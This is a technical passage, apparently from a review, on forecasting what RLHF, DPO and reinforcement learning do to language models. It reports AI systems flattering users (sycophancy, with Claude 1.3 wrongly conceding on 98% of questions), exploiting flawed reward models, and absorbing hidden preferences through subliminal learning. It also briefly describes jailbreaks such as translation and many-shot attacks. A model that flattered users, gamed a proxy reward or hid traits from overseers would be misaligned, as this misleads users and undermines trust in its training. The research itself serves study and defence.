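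Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If β is 0.5, the multipliers are 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.70, 1.85 and 2.73, which add up to 5.28. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL divergence |
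| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 2.54 |

The same calculation would work for any system that assigns probabilities to answers, including a printed table, so knowing the transformer mechanism doesn't help with it. The forecaster needs p₀, which depends on the pretraining text and any earlier fine-tuning, and R, which depends on the annotators and any biases in their choices. In 2022 Korbak and colleagues pointed out that RLHF can be viewed as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior. A strong prior can outweigh the reward, which is why the best of the three answers is still the least common at β = 1.

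Z is too large a sum to compute in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. But a forecaster can estimate the fine-tuned model without any training by drawing many answers from the starting model, scoring them and reweighting them by exp(R/β). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did this with 8,192 answers per prompt in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

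Such an estimate can miss rare answers that RLHF makes common. If the example had a fourth answer, with a starting probability of one in 10,000 and a reward of 6, its multiplier at β = 0.5 would be e¹², or about 163,000, and it would end up with three quarters of the probability. Yet a sample of 8,192 answers would have a 44% chance of not containing it. If the reward of 6 were a reward-model error, the fine-tuned model would mostly write a bad answer that the forecaster might never have seen.

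### When the reward model is wrong

Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, so they do make such mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm the mistakes do. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of those labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

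They optimised with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

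One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest, and the gold model also gave it a good score, 0.48. Among 1,000 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

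Gao and colleagues fitted curves to these averages as functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence. In the table, a and b are fitted constants, and b is unrelated to the penalty strength β. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives the position and height of its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold score | d (a − b d) | d (a − b ln d) |
| Peak at d = | a / 2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
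| Score at the peak | a² / 4b | b exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score back at its starting level | at twice the peak's d | at 2.7 times the peak's d |

Both formulas were chosen by trying various forms on the data. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, where its slope would be infinite. But the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, predicted the new results well when the experiment was later extended to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10.

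The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's number of weights, so researchers can forecast the peak for an untried size. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. The size of the language model mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a law, but the result suggests that a larger language model doesn't automatically exploit a given reward model faster.

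The KL penalty did less than one might expect from the derivation. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Noise in the proxy score explains part of the shortfall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with high proxy scores will tend to have both higher gold scores and more positive noise than average. If the noise varies as much as the gold scores do, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy will, on average, be only one point above average on gold. But under this assumption the average gold score never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward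 model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned to favour longer answers because the longer answers in its training data happened to be better.

The equations for RLHF predict the optimum for a given reward but not the location of the peak, which depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. The study's gold standard was also a network, so the curves leave out any difference between what annotators choose and what they want.

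### What later work changed

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

R(A) = β ln [p*(A) / p₀(A)] + β ln Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z, which nobody can compute, cancels out. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fits such methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

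Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one by treating the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average, and picking the best of n costs a KL divergence of about ln n. A KL budget of K therefore buys a gain of at most σ√(2K). The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, so they can't support a better choice than the best of 2M. Together these limits give

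gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of those answers that would be suitable for a new prompt. Spending more KL than about ln(pM) brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. When the labels contained no errors, the best gold score grew in line with √(ln M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). M and √M fitted far worse, but ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), this 500-fold increase in M would raise it by only 40%.

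The form of this law, unlike that of Gao's curves, comes from a theory that doesn't include the transformer. It gives a ceiling but doesn't derive the decline beyond the peak. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with best-of-n and the reweighting described above, but didn't run reinforcement learning or collect human judgements.

### Compute curves for reinforcement learning

The optimum also doesn't indicate how far a real run will get. If the starting model solves a problem with a checkable answer 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives a success rate above 99% at β = 0.1. Real runs usually level off much lower, and many large ones have no KL penalty.

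Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted a curve to the runs themselves. The pass rate R after an amount of compute C follows

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. At C_mid the model has made half of its total gain. B is close to 2 for ScaleRL, the paper's own recipe. With B = 2, a run has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

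They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve to 45,000. The later measurements followed the curve closely in both cases. From three repeated runs, they estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 0.02. The curve also held for a run that mixed mathematics with programming.

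These forecasts extend only two or three times beyond the data, far less than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores. They also need data from the first part of the run they predict. Developers can use them to decide whether to continue a run or which of several recipes to scale up, but not to replace the run.

The ceiling depends on details that are not in the objective. In an early version of the recipe, computing the final layer's output at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. One program generates the answers and another updates the weights, and small rounding differences between them had been distorting the updates. In the finished recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, though it still helped Scout. Smaller batches of problems gave better results early in training but a lower ceiling.

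Later work casts more doubt on the shape of the curve. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, a curve with no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a logarithmic curve and a sigmoid to 200 steps of training on Qwen3-14B, then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so it would have been hard to choose between them at that point. Afterwards, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicts.

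They also tested the models on other kinds of tasks, whereas Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to problems held out from the training set. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues prove that both curve shapes approximate the course of training over a limited range, under simplifying assumptions including a single training problem. This explains why both fit well but gives no way to choose between them early in a run.

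These compute curves are all fitted laws, and they mostly describe rewards that a program can check. With such rewards, the pass rate on new problems is a close measure of what the developer wants. In RLHF, the reward model's score could keep rising smoothly long after the answers had started to get worse, so these results don't carry over directly to human preferences.

### What the starting model contributes

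The starting model's probabilities appear in the formula for the optimum, but they matter even more during training. In the method that Khatri and Cheng used, the model typically makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, their scores all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance.

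Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, examined how much pretraining this requires. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to snapshots saved during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, it did as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Some runs between these two points failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed, and the paper left them out of its reported scores. A developer should therefore not expect 18% from a single attempt, since that figure describes only successful runs.

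They forecast the result using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Snapshots with a higher pass@k before training also had a higher pass@k afterwards. This is weaker than predicting the gain, because a model that starts ahead can finish ahead even if every model improves by the same amount. For example, a model with 4 billion weights started higher on competition mathematics than the smaller one but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Pretraining data affected the gain more than model size did, since adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain much larger.

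The starting model also affects how training changes performance outside the training subject. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, since the Gemma model had already gone through instruction tuning and the Qwen model had not. Still, a forecast based only on the objective and the training problems would have been the same for both models.

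### Sharpening or expanding abilities

The optimum only reweights answers that the starting model could already produce, so one might expect reinforcement learning to bring out existing abilities without creating new ones. Yue and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2025. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had a few attempts per problem, but fewer when each had very many. Researchers call this pattern sharpening. They call it expansion when the trained model also solves more problems with many attempts, which means a higher pass@k at large k.

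Training can raise a model's score on single attempts while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

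The formula can't produce this decline on a problem used in training. It raises the probability of every right answer relative to every wrong one, so the success rate p can only rise, and so does pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. But benchmark problems are usually not in the training set, so training doesn't reward answers to them. The probabilities of those answers still change because the same weights produce the answers to all problems, and the formula leaves out this connection.

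Cheng and colleagues suggest how this could cause the decline. In their account, a model first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, and then carries it out. Training favours strategies that worked on the training problems. The model then does better on new problems that need one of these strategies, but worse on those that need a strategy it now rarely picks.

Their experiments produced both sharpening and expansion. On mathematics, first-attempt accuracy usually rose while pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, first-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark. Gains were more common where the base model had solved few problems.

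They also compared the strategies in the Qwen model's answers before and after training on mathematics, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses 3% of the time would be missing from 16 answers more often than not.

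Bansal and colleagues explain sharpening differently. In their experiments, reinforcement learning applied to a pretraining snapshot raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that a model that has already seen written solutions merely refines them, while one that hasn't must find its own. This can't be the whole explanation, since Cheng's Qwen model started from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, and its pass@1024 on mathematics still fell. The two results may be compatible, because 32 attempts are too few to reveal losses on problems that the base model solves once in several hundred tries.

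It is also unclear whether one correct answer in 1,024 attempts counts as an ability. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition that Cheng and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who found that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison between base and trained models.

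### Random rewards

If a program assigns rewards at random, every answer has the same expected reward. The factor exp(R/β) is then the same for every answer and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so the optimum is the starting model. The equations therefore predict that training will change nothing.

However, when Shao and colleagues tested this case in 2025, random rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math models by most of the amount that correct rewards did, but did little for Llama and OLMo models. They traced part of the difference to the Qwen models' tendency to reason by writing code, even when they can't run it. This tendency was associated with higher accuracy and increased during training, even when the rewards were random.

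Their explanation for the change involves a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, and over many updates this can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. That tendency was useful in Qwen but not in the other model families. A developer who tests a new reward only on Qwen models could therefore credit the reward with an improvement that random numbers would also have produced.

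## What fine-tuning updates do inside the network

Random rewards changed the Qwen models even though the formula for the optimum predicted no change. A real training run takes a finite number of gradient steps, and each step also changes answers that aren't in the training data. Researchers can write down the effect of one small step almost exactly. That calculation has helped explain why training on preferences can make preferred answers less likely, and how a model trained on lists of numbers can start favouring cats in its answers.

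### How one update changes another answer

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) ask what one gradient step on a training prompt x does to the model's probabilities for a different prompt x′. For an answer y of one token, they obtain

change in ln p(y | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

where η is the learning rate. The three other factors work as follows:

- G is the error on the training example. For every token in the vocabulary, it gives the model's probability minus the target, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest.
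- K measures how strongly the two prompts affect each other through the weights they share. It is large if the weight changes that move the scores for x also move the scores for x′.
- A converts changes in the scores into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, because a token gains only if its score rises by more than that average.

The formula's error is proportional to η², so it is accurate only for small steps. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. A step that teaches the network to label one picture of a 4 as "4" also makes it more likely to label pictures of a 9 as "4", because the two digits look alike and K is large between them.

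The formulas for G and A follow from the loss and the softmax, but K depends on the current weights, so a forecaster has to measure it in the network. This is computationally demanding because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K contains 2.5 billion numbers for each pair of token positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the decomposition to study why models refuse harmless requests, analyses only the first token of each answer and still needs an approximation to fit the calculation into memory.

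Ren and Sutherland mostly used the formula to predict which answers would become more likely and which less likely. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples and regularly measured the probability of various other answers to 500 of the prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, the answers in the training data became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of them became slightly more likely at first, because they resemble the training answers, and then less likely, because all probabilities must add up to 1. Scrambled versions of the training answers, which have little in common with normal English, became less likely from the start.

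Fine-tuning also made the model more likely to respond to one question with the training-set answer to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases it learned for another. The probability of these whole answers rose but remained extremely low, so the result supports their suggestion but doesn't show how many real errors arise this way.

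### The squeezing effect

Supervised fine-tuning only pushes answers up. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on people's comparisons, also pushes the rejected answer down. If the push has strength s and the rejected token is r, gradient descent on the final layer changes the scores as follows:

- the score of r falls by s × (1 − p_r)
- the score of every other token i rises by s × pᵢ

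Tokens that are already likely therefore get the largest boost. Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities in the first column below, and s is 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

When training pushes down D, the score of A rises by 0.80 and that of B by only 0.15. Before rescaling, these changes multiply their probabilities by 2.23 and 1.16. The probabilities now total 2.00, so rescaling divides each by 2.00 and leaves B with little more than half its former share. A gains 0.09, mostly from B and C, since D had only 0.01 to lose. If training pushes down A instead, all the others gain.

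Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely other token always gains it. Whether the remaining tokens gain or lose depends on the distribution, but they tend to lose when one token dominates and the rejected token is already improbable. Both conditions are common in DPO, because language models are usually confident about the next token and the rejected answers often come from people or other models.

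This squeezing could make even preferred answers less likely, as several groups had already observed. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which can widen while both become less likely. However, the proof covers only the downward push on one token, with all layers but the last held fixed. When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, the two pushes together raise the preferred token's score and lower the rejected token's, without changing the other scores or causing squeezing. The two answers share their preceding text only up to the first token at which they differ. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates after that, but leave a full analysis of how the pushes interact to future work.

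To find out where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The sum of these rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the answers it trained on more slowly, from −130 to −90. Meanwhile, almost all the other answers they tracked became less likely. The favoured tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training.

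Ren and Sutherland also used the account to propose fine-tuning the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so pushing them down later should reduce the probability of other answers less. They tested this on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. Before DPO, the model trained on both kinds of answer was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons with the one trained only on preferred answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. This is better evidence for the account than its explanation of the decline, because the prediction was counterintuitive and came before the result, though the test involved only one small model.

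A developer can use the same reasoning to choose training data. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies it to models that also process images, and links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns very low probability. Squeezing should be weaker if the model generates the rejected answers itself, since those are usually probable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem, and proposes a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

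The squeezing effect is one of the few results about fine-tuning that come almost entirely from the mechanism. It requires only a softmax and gradient descent, and it occurs in simple classifiers as well as in transformers. But predicting which answer will gain probability also requires knowing the model's current probabilities, which come from its earlier training.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a stranger side effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

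1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat, though a person reading the lists would have no reason to expect this. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B. Others have since found it in Gemma 3, but Nief and colleagues did not find it in Llama 3.1.

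Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why it can happen. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and that a small amount of training moves the teacher's weights by d. The student then takes one small gradient step to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For small d, the gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's is about J d, and with a squared-error loss

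student's step = η Jᵀ J d

Multiplying this step by the teacher's own change gives

(student's step) · d = η |J d|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher in this first step. It moves towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the unrelated outputs at all.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, and the teacher's training raised the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. On an unrelated input, the output rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and by 2 per unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 higher than the student's. With η = 0.1, the student's step raises its weights by 0.05 and 0.10. Its distance from the teacher's weights falls from 0.32 to 0.25, although it was trained only on the teacher's output for the unrelated input.

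If the teacher's change came from a gradient step on some task, a step in the same direction lowers the student's loss on that task or leaves it unchanged. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this on handwritten digits, using a set-up introduced by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra "ghost" outputs with no task. The researchers trained the teacher on the digits alone, then trained the student to copy only the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit or a label, but it classified digits far better than chance.

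The proof fails if the two models start from different weights. The gap between their outputs then reflects their different starting points as well as the teacher's training, and the models have different tables J. The product is no longer a square and can be negative. Li and colleagues found that the digit experiment strictly required a shared starting point. Cloud and colleagues likewise concluded that number lists transmit a preference only between models with the same base.

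Gradient descent therefore explains an effect that someone judging the lists by their content would not predict.

### From the theorem to language models

The theorem predicts only the direction of the first small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps can drift away from the teacher's change even while the student gets better at matching the outputs. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the standard number experiment, because the teacher there has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt, which makes the d in the proof zero.

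*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for this case. A prompt about cats shifts the network's internal activity in roughly the same direction whatever the task. Gradients computed on the teacher's lists have a small, consistent component along that direction, and training builds the shift into the student's weights. In these experiments, the component grew only with adaptive versions of gradient descent, such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) obtained transfer with plain gradient descent on all the weights of Pythia-160M, so transfer doesn't always require an adaptive method.

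The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 1 leaves 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat 87% of the time with rank 1, compared with 3% when training could change all the weights.

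Restricting the update strengthened the transfer, although Feng and colleagues had argued that it would do the opposite, since a restricted update should leave the model closer to its original behaviour. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, as did training on more lists, provided they were new. They suggest that all these measures favour simple solutions. A student can match the lists by learning many small facts about which digits tend to follow which, or by adopting one general shift that produces all the lists and also carries the preference for cats. The theorem doesn't determine which solution training will find, and its guarantee about the first step is compatible with both 3% and 87%.

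Nief and colleagues reported that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, because lower ranks need higher learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell almost steadily as the rank rose. They chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so the 87% figure reflects a favourable set-up, and a developer should not expect to reach it by accident.

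The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the prompt. In an experiment by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After fine-tuning on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. When both training and testing used a prompt saying that the model was ChatGPT, the figure reached 98%. No theory in this literature predicts these numbers.

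The theorem also doesn't predict which preferences will transfer. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none for a more complex attitude, that AI is superior to humans. Shuffling the numbers within a reply destroys the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network, in which similar outputs needn't come from similar inputs. On this account, only a student with the same internal connections can recover the preference from the exact numbers.

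Transfer between different base models is weak but apparently possible; Feng and colleagues found a little with number lists. A related method, in which the teacher answers ordinary requests and a filter removes any mention of its preference, transfers that preference between different models more readily. Later studies found that the filtered answers still contained hints of the preference that people and other models could often detect, so ordinary learning from content may explain this transfer.

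### What inspection finds after training

The decomposition and the theorem are used to derive an update's effects from the network as it was before the update. Other researchers compare networks before and after fine-tuning. In 2024 Lee and colleagues examined a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to avoid toxic language. The features that promote toxic words were still in its weights, almost unchanged, but training had shifted the network's internal activity so that it rarely activated them. The researchers could bring the toxic language back by making these features easier to activate.

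*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) cites a similar finding from artificial tasks, where fine-tuning formed a "wrapper" around abilities from pretraining, and further fine-tuning could easily remove that wrapper. These results give a developer reason to doubt that a behaviour has gone just because the model no longer shows it, but a developer can't use them to predict where in the network the next fine-tuning run will bypass existing abilities.

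Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of a model's weights and left the others exactly as they were. The effects of such training may still be broad, because the number of weights that training can adjust is a poor guide to how far behaviour changes. In the cat experiments, the most restricted updates transmitted the preference best.

Nuti and colleagues measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. At each layer, they give the same internal state to the original and the fine-tuned version of that layer. The original's output is the pretraining part, P, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning part, F. They add up each part over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and calculate

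tuning contribution = |ΣF| / (|ΣP| + |ΣF|)

The split is exact for any transformer and requires no knowledge of its circuits. The contribution was much lower for ordinary web text than for conversations, as expected. Three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) reduced the contribution in all seven open models the researchers tested. One kind translates a harmful request into a language with little training text, and another puts many examples of harmful answers before the request.

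In Llama 13B, when one successful and one failed attack were compared at random, the successful one had the lower contribution about 87% of the time (an AUC of 0.87). This correlation doesn't prove that the weaker contribution lets the attack succeed, but Nuti and colleagues also changed the size of F directly, and the model's behaviour changed with it. Increasing F by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

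This measure can help predict how a finished model will respond to a new prompt, but it can't forecast the result of fine-tuning because calculating F requires the fine-tuned weights.

### Forecasts from short trial runs

A developer can estimate whether a fine-tuning run is worth its cost by trying the first few steps, without relying on theory. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes each planned run with 24 numbers. Fourteen come from the dataset, such as its size, its repetitiveness and how well the base model predicts its text. The other ten come from a trial of 100 training steps, and include how fast the loss falls and how much the gradients fluctuate. A standard statistical method based on decision trees then learns from past runs to predict the final score from these numbers.

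Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times and set 370 of the runs aside for testing. On these, the method's typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of its forecasts were within 3 points of the true score. It did better than extending the trial run's loss curve in a straight line. In an example with ten planned runs, six of which would fail, skipping the predicted failures saved 37% of the computing time.

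These are the most accurate numerical forecasts of fine-tuning described here, and they use the least theory. Like a scaling law, they depend on measurements of earlier runs. The forecaster also has to choose in advance which score to predict, and the main experiments used accuracy on the MMLU exams. A student model could acquire a preference for cats from number lists and still match its predicted MMLU score exactly, so the forecast would not reveal the change.

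## Predicting side effects from what raters and graders reward

A forecaster can anticipate changes that an exam score misses by asking what earns reward during training and expecting the model to do more of it. This behavioural approach relies on facts about the annotators, or about the program or model that grades the answers. Its best-studied prediction concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users who need correcting.

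### How a bias in comparisons reaches the model

Suppose annotators compare two answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores the agreeing answer ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points, higher. Optimising against this reward can amplify the annotators' slight preference. At the optimum, RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the starting model agrees in 20% of its answers, that share rises to 23% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.1 and 93% at β = 0.05.

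Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general condition for such a rise. On a given prompt, agreement becomes more common if it correlates positively with exp(R/β) among the starting model's answers, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. When the penalty is strong, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the reward model fits the annotators' choices exactly, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

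Counting wins can therefore mislead. If the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth, it wins about 54% of the time overall. But its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09, so the reward model gives the correcting answer a higher reward on average. With a weak penalty, even the average reward can mislead, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the rest.

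### Agreement with the user

In 2021, before anyone had measured this side effect in commercial assistants, Ajeya Cotra warned that training on human judgements could produce answers that appeal to people but are wrong, though she did not estimate how often. Perez and colleagues found early evidence of it in 2022. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) credits both and confirms the effect, reporting sycophancy in all five assistants tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

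To find out whether annotators reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the annotators' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but annotators also favoured truthful answers. These results suggest that training on such preferences would increase both agreement and truthfulness, but they don't show which would prevail when the user is wrong.

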